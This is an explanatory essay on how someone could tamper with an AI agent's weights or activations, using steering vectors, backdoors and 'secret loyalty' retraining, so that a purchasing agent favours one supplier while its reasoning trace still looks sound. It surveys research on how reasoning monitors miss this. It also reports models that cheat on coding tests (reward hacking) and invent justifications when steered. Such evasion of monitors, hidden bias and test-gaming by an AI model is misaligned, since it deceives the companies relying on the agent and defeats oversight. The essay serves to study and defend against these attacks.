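# Tampering with an AI agent's weights or activations when its written reasoning covers the change

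## What is the attack, and what does a reasoning monitor see?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an ordering system, so that it can carry out tasks. Many current agents write out their reasoning before they act. Developers read this reasoning, or have a second model read it, to catch an agent that is about to do something it should not. Someone who can alter the model itself may be able to evade this check. They can push the agent's decisions in a direction they choose, and the agent may then write sensible reasons for the decisions that result.

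Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to order printer paper, and two suppliers offer the same paper at the same price. Supplier A delivers in two days and has an average rating of 4.5. Supplier B delivers in three days and has a rating of 4.7. The company has no reason to prefer either, and an unaltered agent might split a hundred orders about evenly between them. Someone then alters the model so that it favours B. The agent writes that both suppliers meet the deadline, that B's reviews are a little better, and that it will therefore order from B. All of this is true. If the change had favoured A, the agent could have written just as truthfully that A delivers a day sooner.

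The even split is a simplification. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop and found that agents' choices shifted substantially and predictably. Choices also depend on the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a routine update to one of Google's Gemini models, with no tampering, moved a substantial share of purchases between products and turned a preference for the bottom row of the page into a preference for the top row. So a company may not have a stable record of neutral behaviour to compare a lean against. The lean itself is fairly realistic. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, tilted models' product recommendations towards chosen brands by interfering with their internal computation, and a defence applied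 during the run cut the success rate by 80%.

### Weights, activations and the written trace

A language model stores what it learns in training as weights, billions of numbers in a file. The weights stay the same for every user and every request until somebody edits or replaces the file. When the model processes a text, it combines the weights with that text to compute a second set of numbers, the activations. These differ from one input to the next and disappear after the run unless someone records them.

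Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel: each component reads the vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If h₀ is the vector as the token enters the stack, the first layer computes

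h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + f₁

where a₁ comes from attention, the part of the layer that looks back at earlier positions, and f₁ comes from a feed-forward network that works on the current position alone. The second layer does the same to h₁, and so on upwards. Because each layer only adds, anything an outsider puts into the vector halfway up stays in the sum, and every layer above it takes that altered sum as its input, unless some later layer happens to add the opposite. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software around the model picks one.

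That produces a single token. To get a sentence, the software appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text this loop produces before the answer or action. Once the agent has written "B's reviews are", its input contains those words as well as the supplier listings, and the model computes the next token from both.

Within one step, information moves up through the model's layers and forward along the text, but never back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that only a written token can carry a result from a high layer back to a low one. A long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. This is the main argument for reading the trace.

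It also means that a push can spread in two ways. Attention at later positions reads the altered activations at earlier positions directly, which the text doesn't record. The altered activations also make some words more likely, such as "reviews" instead of "delivery", and those words become input for everything that follows. A monitor that reads text sees only the words. By the time the agent places its order, it may have written out much of the case for B, and an untampered model continuing from the same text might well choose B too.

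### Steering, probes and backdoors

Researchers use the name steering for changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The formula is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and position, as the model computed it. The steering vector v has the same number of entries as h and points in a direction associated with some behaviour. The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative value pushes it away, and zero has no effect. The remaining layers receive the result, h′, in place of h. For the purchasing agent, v would point from "order from A" towards "order from B".

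*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to the decision whether to call a tool. Its v was a direction that separated cases where a model went on to call a tool from cases where it did not. Adding v made some models call tools they would not otherwise have called, and subtracting it suppressed calls they would have made. The models often argued for the new decision in their reasoning. Steering can also change how a model reasons. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) found directions in three small reasoning models for habits such as expressing uncertainty or abandoning one approach for another. Steering along these directions strengthened or weakened each habit on tasks that had not been used to find them.

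Most steering is benign, and researchers developed it as a tool for studying and adjusting models. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is appealing because it usually needs less data than further training, takes few resources to apply and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The paper is mainly about how unreliable steering can be, which also matters to an attacker. The unchanged parameters are a problem for defenders. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Noise Out, Bias In* that an audit of the weights or the prompt finds nothing when the interference happens at run time, so they call for audits of the serving stack, the software that runs the model for its users.

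A probe reads activations where steering writes to them. It is a simple classifier that someone trains to detect one property from the model's activations, and in its usual form it computes

p = σ(w · h)

The probe has its own weights w, one for each entry of h. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes to predict the tool decision from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probes scored above 0.90 in all four pairings of two models and two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three. Much of the decision could therefore be read from the activations before the model had written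 any reasoning for a monitor to read. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, though. Showing that the model uses it requires intervening and checking whether the behaviour changes, as the steering experiments did.

An attacker can also edit the weights. The change then affects every run on every machine that loads the edited file, and the attacker needs no further access. The change could be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. The purchasing agent could then show no bias in any test and favour B only later, when those conditions are met. A weight change could also make the agent favour B slightly all the time.

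### What a reasoning monitor reads

A reasoning monitor is a person or a model that reads the reasoning trace for signs of trouble. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated monitor that reads the trace alongside other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions, so that a developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls it typical for one frontier agent to watch another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text.

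How much the monitor can reveal depends on which text it gets. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access, ordered by their distance from the computation: the activations, the raw trace, a summarised or filtered trace, and an explanation written for the user. Each step away can lose information. A summary may drop the hedging and changes of mind in the raw text, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Outside customers often get only a summary. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw trace. Google shows the full text in its console, but its programming interface returns only a cryptographic signature. A company that rents its purchasing agent may therefore be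 checking only a summary of the agent's reasoning.

Even the raw trace may not be faithful, which here means reporting what actually produced the decision. A trace can be true without being faithful. The purchasing agent's statements about delivery and reviews are accurate, but they leave out the reason the order went to B. One could object that the push might work by making the model give more weight to reviews, in which case the sentence about reviews describes a real step in the computation. Li and colleagues define faithfulness for a single step in roughly this way, requiring that the activations encode the step's content and that this encoding help cause the output. Each sentence in the agent's trace could pass that test while the trace as a whole omitted the deciding cause, which the company would need to know to understand why its orders keep going to B.

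Faithfulness also differs from monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well an overseer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Li and colleagues show that monitoring can fail for reasons other than unfaithful reasoning. They gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. For the main model they studied, the jury graded 42% of the analyses exactly right, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. The jury had all the information it needed, and a dishonest trace could not explain the failure, because comparing an analysis with a reference answer does not depend on how the analysis was produced. In their other case study, a monitor could detect when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer,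 but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success revealed little about the trace.

Developers also expect monitoring through the trace to get harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) bases that conclusion on two admittedly imperfect measures, how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Tampering does not depend on these trends, because the model needs no skill at concealment.

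### The threat model

The attacker can change the weights before the model runs, or the activations while it runs. The attacker cannot edit the company's instructions, the supplier listings, the monitor, or the trace once the model has written it. Published studies of weight tampering make similar assumptions. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker can read and rewrite the model file but sees none of the victim's queries, outputs or activations once the model is in use. In *SilentCall* (2026), the attacker publishes the model, and the victim may watch its tool calls but does not inspect its weights. An attacker who steers activations at run time, by contrast, does not need to touch the model file but does need some access to the system that runs it.

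The attacker wants more orders for supplier B over many purchases, without a drop in quality that would prompt anyone to investigate. This modest aim makes the attack harder to detect, because B is a defensible choice every time. If B were slower, more expensive and worse reviewed, the listings would contradict any argument for it.

The monitor reads the instructions, the listings, the complete raw trace and the order, which is more than many customers get. It does not see the weights or activations, and it has no second run of the same order on an untampered model. It can confirm that B's rating is 4.7, that three days meets the deadline, and that the choice is reasonable, but it cannot tell from one trace whether the untampered agent would have picked A given the same facts.

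### Malicious input and hidden aims

Two better-known problems can lead to the same biased order. In one, somebody plants text in the agent's input. A seller might rewrite a product page to appeal to AI shoppers, or hide an instruction in it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites work in which crafted page content led commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. A monitor can read the text that causes this bias, whereas in the tampering case the supplier pages contain no such text. The agent may even mention the planted text in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a trace containing the words "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

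The other problem is a model that has acquired its own aims and conceals them. The trace can help here too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that when a harmful action requires reasoning, a monitor can catch it only if the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in the trace in readable form. Korbak and colleagues note that models that feign good goals often reveal the pretense in their chains of thought, but they warn that a trace can look benign when the model does the harmful reasoning in its activations.

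The purchasing agent's model may contain no harmful reasoning. The attacker had the motive to favour B and worked out the scheme beforehand. The tampering gives the model only a bias towards B, and the model can choose between two good suppliers without plotting. It need not represent that anyone changed it, so a monitor that searches the trace for intent may find none because the model has none.

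This attack can overlap with hidden aims. Someone who retrains the weights could give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve the interests of a particular person or group. Such a model might reason about how to serve B and avoid notice, so its trace could contain incriminating reasoning, as could the trace of any other model with concealed aims.

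## What does a model write when its decision is pushed from inside?

The purchasing agent can argue for supplier B without exaggerating, because B is a good supplier. Researchers who have tested this kind of interference have mostly given the model a harder task. They pushed it away from a decision it had made for good reasons, often the correct one, and then read what it wrote as it reached the new decision. Many of the texts contain a mistake that a careful reader could find, but some do not. How noticeable the interference is seems to depend on how hard the new decision is to justify.

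### Pushing a model into or out of a tool call

In their tool-call experiments, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two small reasoning models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-4B (4 billion weights) and GLM-Z1-9B (9 billion). The test cases came from two public benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each When2Call request comes with a list of tools, and the right response may be to call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools cannot help. The BFCL requests included some that one of the offered tools could serve and some that none could.

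The probes' predictions before any reasoning agreed with those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the later predictions matched the model's actions almost perfectly. So reasoning seems to have changed the outcome in some cases, but not in most.

For the steering tests, the researchers set aside 100 requests for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. They pushed towards a tool call on requests where the untouched model had not made one, and away from a tool call on requests where it had. The flip rate, which is the share of these decisions that changed, ranged from 11% to 79% at the strongest setting.

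| Model | When2Call, pushed away from a call | When2Call, pushed towards a call | BFCL, pushed away from a call | BFCL, pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

GLM-Z1-9B's decisions flipped least often on When2Call and most often on BFCL, where the researchers also steered it more strongly, so these figures don't show that either model is more resistant to steering. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions flipped. The flips therefore came from the particular direction, and general disturbance or ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain them.

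One request was to play "baby Shark", and the only available tool set the audio volume. The untouched model reasoned that it had no way to play a song and told the user so. The steered model also wrote that the user wanted music and that the function only changed the volume. It then raised the possibility that the user might mean this function, concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Nobody had asked for a volume of 100, and the trace contains the same objection that had stopped the untouched model. Anyone who reads the trace alongside the tool list can see that the argument fails.

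A push in the other direction could produce subtler text. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the untouched model wrote five sentences of reasoning and then searched for one. The steered model wrote nearly three times as much, raised the concern that "Pleasanton" lacked a state while the tool's example location included one, and ended by asking the user for more details. A cautious assistant might well ask for a missing state, so a reader without the shorter trace for comparison could easily find nothing odd.

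### How often the text gave something away

Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the texts from the strongest setting. Each saw the request, the tools, the untouched response and the steered response, and put the steered response into one of six categories. One category, "no meaningful difference", is for steered text that differs from the original only on the surface. The judges never agreed on that category for a flipped decision, but they agreed on one of the other five for 249 of about 355 flips. Their verdicts, totaled across both models and both benchmarks, were as follows.

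| Category | What the steered text does | Pushed towards a call | Pushed away from a call | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support | Invents facts, settings or user wishes to justify the action | 108 | 4 | 112 |
| Constraint override | Mentions an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, and dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Decision instability | Argues towards one action, then changes direction | 4 | 32 | 36 |
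| Inflated deliberation | Hedges and re-examines much more than the original | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Seamless divergence | Argues fluently for the new action, with no visible conflict | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| Total | | 161 | 88 | 249 |

Only 24 of the 249 flips, just under 10%, came with a seamless argument, but the judges had help that a reader of a single trace would lack. They saw the original response beside the steered one, and they knew which was which and in which direction the researchers had pushed. Inflated deliberation can't be defined without the original response. Decision instability is visible in a single trace, but untampered models waver too. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed an untampered agent through a small grid maze and found that its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Excluding these two patterns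 and the seamless arguments leaves 160 flips, or 64%, in which the model invented something or dismissed an obstacle. A reader could check those against the request and the tool descriptions.

The requests themselves probably explain why nearly all of those 160 came from pushes towards a tool call. The untouched model had usually declined to call a tool because none fitted or information was missing, so a model pushed into a call had to invent something or ignore something. A model pushed away from a call only needs a reason for caution, and it can nearly always find one. About a quarter of the flips away from a call were seamless, compared with one of the 161 flips towards a call. If this explanation is right, the text shows fewer signs of the push when the new decision is easier to defend. The purchasing agent's choice between two good suppliers is easier to defend than most of the flipped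 decisions in these benchmarks.

The judges disagreed about the remaining flips, roughly 30% of the total. On BFCL, when the push was towards a call, they mostly disagreed about whether the text invented support or overrode a constraint, and either would leave a flaw to find. But when Qwen3-4B was pushed not to call a tool on When2Call, they most often disagreed about whether the text was inflated deliberation or a seamless argument, so the true number of seamless flips is probably somewhat above 24. The paper also makes the agreement look more impressive than it is by comparing it with a chance of 1 in 36, which is the chance that two judges picking at random both choose one particular category. The chance that they match on any category is 1 in 6, and the actual agreement was still far higher than that.

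### Longer reasoning as a sign of interference

Steered models usually wrote longer reasoning traces. When steering flipped the decision, the average trace grew in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, by 5% in one and by just over 100% in another. Traces also grew in several of the groups where the model kept its original decision, so a longer trace can be a sign of steering that failed to change the decision. When a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, the model made the same tool call with and without steering, but the steered trace was 3.6 times as long and full of doubts about whether the tool accepted states.

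Using length as an alarm has a serious problem, though, because the untampered model had already reasoned at greater length about the decisions that flipped. In all eight combinations, the original traces were longer on average for decisions that later flipped than for decisions that held, and in four of them they were more than twice as long. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, pushed away from tool calls, the untampered traces for decisions that later flipped averaged 537 tokens, while the tampered traces for decisions that held averaged 477. An alarm set at 500 tokens would tend to flag those untampered traces and miss the tampered ones.

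The same pattern suggests that steering works best on close decisions, if long reasoning indicates a close decision. But steering can also flip decisions that don't appear close. In the salon search, the probe's estimate of the chance of a tool call was over 99.9% before the decision flipped.

Untampered traces also vary a lot in length for ordinary reasons. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues studied how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b solved mathematics problems. Its traces averaged 688 tokens when it confidently considered a different answer along the way, and 306 when it went straight to its final answer. To use length as a sign of tampering, a defender therefore needs to know what is normal for the same model on the same kind of request, and ideally to have the untampered trace for that exact request. Over thousands of orders, a company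 might notice its agent's average trace growing, but a model update or a run of awkward orders could also cause that.

### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked more closely at how arguments for a pushed answer go wrong. Their five models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, have 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They write out steps when prompted, but they are not reasoning models, which developers train specifically to deliberate before answering. In four tasks, the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from a few facts about the order of some objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

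The researchers took the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The resulting vector w served both as a probe and as a steering vector. As a probe, it scored a new question by how closely the activations aligned with w. The AUC was above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social acceptability, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. On logical deduction it fell to between 0.69 and 0.88. Cox and colleagues expected this, because the answers to those questions depend more on written reasoning. Gemma 2 9B got 65% of the deduction questions right without reasoning and 90% with it. If a model works out its answer while writing, its activations beforehand contain less information about that answer.

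The steering test used questions that a model had answered correctly. The researchers pushed the model along w towards the wrong answer and compared the effect with that of a random push of the same size at right angles to w, drawn afresh for each question. They needed this control because any large disturbance can wreck a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on balanced yes-or-no questions will change about half of its answers. Under random pushes, the share of changed answers tended to level off at around half. Steering along w flipped more answers than the random pushes did, most clearly in the two largest models. Those models were about as easy to steer along w as the small ones, but random pushes disturbed them less.

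The researchers sorted the traces behind the flipped answers by whether all the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. They called a trace a confabulation if it had a false premise but its conclusion followed. For example, one model was asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw, and it originally answered correctly that it was not. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player, which implies the opposite answer. In a non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. In one case, a steered model was told that a jeep was older than a wagon and a sports car was older than the jeep. It correctly deduced that the sports car was older than the wagon, but then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest. The researchers called a trace a hallucination if its premises were false and its conclusion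 did not follow.

These faults need different checks, because a monitor that tests only the logic will pass the Messi trace and one that tests only the facts will pass the sports car trace. Some confabulations are much harder to dispute than Messi's change of sport. A human reader might accept the reasoning of one steered model that was asked whether "telling on people" was appropriate. It redescribed this as whistleblowing, called whistleblowing commendable and answered yes.

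In a sample of 200 classified traces, 108 were hallucinations, 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments. The other 5 were labeled sound, which the researchers attribute to judge error because every answer in the sample was wrong. The judge was a single language model that knew the right answers, and it gave the same label 81.5% of the time when it classified the traces again. The sample mixes gentle pushes with very strong ones, and hallucination became more common as the pushes grew stronger. More than half of these traces were incoherent, but an attacker who needs to shift a decision only slightly may leave far fewer incoherent traces.

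When Cox and colleagues tried a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, their probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms. Steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. They suspect that a reasoning model depends more on what it writes and less on any answer it starts with. Findings from the maze agent, which ran on the same model, fit that view. Okcu and colleagues could redirect its moves by giving it reasoning text from a different decision, but the edits they tried on its activations gave them little control.

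Two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, flipped in up to 79% of cases, so gpt-oss-20b's low flip rate doesn't show that reasoning models in general resist steering. The rate could reflect the steering method more than the model. Gpt-oss-20b has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

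### Cheating in a composed tone

The models discussed so far are small, and their mistakes are often crude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt it, then derived a vector for that emotion from the model's activations on those stories. The "desperate" vector represents the concept of desperation. The researchers stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

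They then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, described in Anthropic's summary, also titled *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution was too slow, it found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Researchers call satisfying the test without doing the task reward hacking. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and spiked when the model considered cheating.

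Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often across a set of similar tasks, and steering with the "calm" vector made it cheat less. Steering against the "calm" vector also increased cheating, and the text showed obvious signs of trouble, with the model breaking into capital letters and wondering whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text contained no sign of emotion, and Anthropic describes the reasoning as "composed and methodical". This is evidence that steering can change behavior without disturbing the tone of the reasoning, but the share of such cases is not in the summary.

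A composed tone hides the push, but a monitor that compares the code with the task could still flag the shortcut, whatever made the model write it. The same check wouldn't work on the purchasing agent, because an order from B is not wrong in itself. The experiment also shows that a push need not be aimed at a particular decision to affect it. The "desperate" vector came from stories about emotions, not examples of cheating, yet it changed how often the model cheated. A defender who searches a model's activations for something like "order from B" might therefore be looking for the wrong thing.

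### Why the model argues for the new decision

If a push changes the start of a model's reasoning, the rest may follow, because the model reads what it has already written. Cox and colleagues replaced models' correct reasoning with a subtly altered version that implied the wrong answer. On the anachronism task, the models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases. Only 2% to 14% of answers changed when the researchers removed the reasoning altogether, which suggests that the models mostly did not need the text to reach an answer, even though they often followed it when it was altered.

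Results from Qwen3-4B are consistent with this. Esakkiraja and colleagues found the model harder to steer with its reasoning switched off, on both benchmarks and in both directions. On When2Call, the strongest push towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. On average, reasoning seems to have amplified the push rather than corrected it. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from refusals, where steering appears to bias the reasoning, which then drives the decision.

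Steering may also change the answer without first changing the written reasoning. In a non-entailment, the written premises still support the old answer, but the model gives the new one. This suggests to Cox and colleagues that the decision can bypass the reasoning. But they acknowledge that their steering was still active while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have only changed the choice between "yes" and "no" at the end. Stopping the steering before the final answer would help to settle this.

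Models also argue for answers they settled on early when nobody has tampered with them. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and letting it reason at length barely helped. In one typical trace, it weighed walking speed, weather and effort, and mentioned the question of where the car was only once. A tool for reading activations also detected a lean towards walking before the model answered, even in most of the few runs that ended correctly. The one-sided case for walking looks a lot like what steering produces, but this is one question and one model, and Jo calls the activation results preliminary.

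How early a model settles on a decision varies with the model and the task. The average probability the maze agent gave its eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 at the start of its reasoning to 0.92 by the last quarter. It typically settled on a move about halfway through. Scalena and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Gemma-4-26B often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These figures cover only cases in which reasoning improved the model's answer. They exclude questions the model could already answer at the start, so early commitment may be more common than they suggest.

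After that point the models often went on hedging and rechecking, with little effect. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning after the model had settled, it kept its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they did so before that point. A monitor may mistake the later passages for real reconsideration, which they mostly are not.

The reason models work this way is still conjecture. Cox and colleagues suggest that it is efficient. A model with limited time gains little by rederiving an answer it already has, and if its first answer is usually right, it should usually discount reasoning that contradicts that answer. The same habit would produce confabulation when someone pushes the first answer in the wrong direction. This explanation is plausible, but none of their experiments tests it.

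In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) interfered with six open reasoning models so that they misjudged what the user had asked for. When the prompt contradicted this false belief, the models sometimes invented a mistake or change of mind by the user to explain the conflict. Ou suspects that these polite explanations come from training the models to be helpful assistants. Ordinary steering did not reproduce the effect.

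It is also unclear whether steering changes the model's decision directly or changes how the model represents the facts. Cox and colleagues think their vectors more likely carry general concepts such as "implausible" than a specific decision. In that case, the model is reasoning normally from a distorted view of the facts, rather than justifying a decision that steering imposed. Both research groups kept steering while the model wrote, so their experiments cannot show that changing an early decision is enough on its own. The two accounts may look identical to someone who reads only the trace.

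### Larger models and closer choices

Apart from the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steering results above come from open models with at most 32 billion weights, which are far weaker than the best current systems. A stronger model might notice that its conclusion doesn't follow, or it might write a better argument for it, and it is hard to guess which. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, larger models were less affected by random pushes, but not clearly less affected by pushes along the direction that changes the decision.

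Most of the decisions were also between two options, and researchers built the vectors by contrasting examples of one with examples of the other. A real purchasing agent may compare ten suppliers and decide how much to order and when. In these studies, researchers did not test whether a push can steer a model towards one supplier out of ten as cleanly as towards "yes" over "no", or what the model would then write about the other nine.

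A bigger gap for the purchasing agent is that the benchmarks have right answers. Cox and colleagues flipped only correct answers, and in their scheme a steered trace with true premises and a valid conclusion should never occur. When two suppliers are equally good, such a trace could be the usual result. The 10% rate of seamless flips in the tool experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how often the purchasing agent's text would look clean. I expect the share to be much higher, but none of these studies measured it.

 

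Two experiments come closer to a choice of that kind. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities, and steered it with an emotion vector while it read some of the options. The "blissful" vector raised those options by an average of 212 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, an option 212 points ahead of another wins about 77 comparisons in 100. A shift that large would be valuable to a supplier competing with an evenly matched rival. But the model answered with a single letter, so there is no written reasoning to examine. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports a small test that does include reasoning, in which Qwen3-8B was steered while it chose software libraries for programming tasks. The paper presents this test as an early exploration.

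All of these experiments changed activations during the run. Someone who retrains the weights could change both the decision and the style of the reasoning, so the text might lack the hesitation and extra length that steering often caused. It might also contain new oddities. Steering results cannot show which is more likely.

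## When would a monitor that reads the reasoning still notice?

A monitor is most likely to notice tampering when the agent cannot reach a decision without working it out in writing. Suppose the purchasing agent has to split an order for forty items among ten suppliers at the lowest total cost, and each supplier has its own bulk discounts and delivery charges. The agent will probably need pages of arithmetic. If someone has pushed it towards supplier B, and B does not belong in the cheapest split, those pages must contain a wrong price, a missing discount, a wrong total, or an order that doesn't follow from the totals. A monitor that redoes the sums can find the error. When the agent is only choosing between two suppliers of printer paper, it can settle on B before it writes anything, and then its sentences about reviews only have to be reasonable.

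### Reasoning as computation and reasoning as justification

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that justifies an answer it could have reached anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument: in the known cases where a model's reasoning left out what had influenced it, the model had not needed the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued that a monitor can rely on the reasoning much more when the model does need it. In their tests, models no longer followed an influence without acknowledging it once doing so took several steps of arithmetic.

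According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning do far better than monitors that see only actions and final outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports that longer reasoning traces are generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model performs about equally well and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

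*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* tests the distinction more directly. Duzan and Stickland gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which of two flights to book. They then added a passing remark to the prompt, for example that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices, and kept the cases in which the model switched its choice. A second model read the reasoning and judged whether the remark had played a part. Even though it was told which remark to look for, it detected the influence in only 12% of the switches.

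The researchers then made the remark harder to use by replacing the single fact with a chain of statements scattered through the prompt: one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and a regulator fined the baggage company for withholding overtime pay. To hold this against the airline, the model had to connect the statements, and it mostly did so in writing. Detection rose to 51%, which supports the distinction, but the monitor still missed about half of the switches.

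### Fewer tasks need written reasoning

Stronger models could handle longer chains without writing anything down. Six links were enough to make most of the seven models write out their reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures this kind of ability more generally, by the length of the tasks that models can complete without written reasoning. That length has doubled roughly every year.

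UK AISI's monitoring report of December 2026 shows a much larger jump in models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

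OpenAI has studied the causes and found that models reason better without writing when they predict text better in their initial training, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. These findings are more worrying than those of *Monitoring Monitorability* a year earlier, in which reinforcement learning did not seem to make models materially harder to monitor.

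UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Monitoring never protected the printer-paper order, because no model needs to write anything to choose between A and B. It does protect the forty-item order for now, but may stop doing so as models learn to do more of the arithmetic without writing it down.

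### Necessary reasoning can still leave out the influence

A model that needs its written reasoning to reach an answer may still not mention a factor that changed the answer. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model making a medical diagnosis. It might need written steps to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account all at once when it names the disease. Or the age might slightly bias many written steps that are mainly about other things. In both cases the model needs the reasoning but never needs to mention age. The researchers expect a monitor to do well only when the model must spend a long enough run of consecutive steps on the influence itself. They think it very likely that Emmons and colleagues tested tasks of this kind, which would explain the encouraging results.

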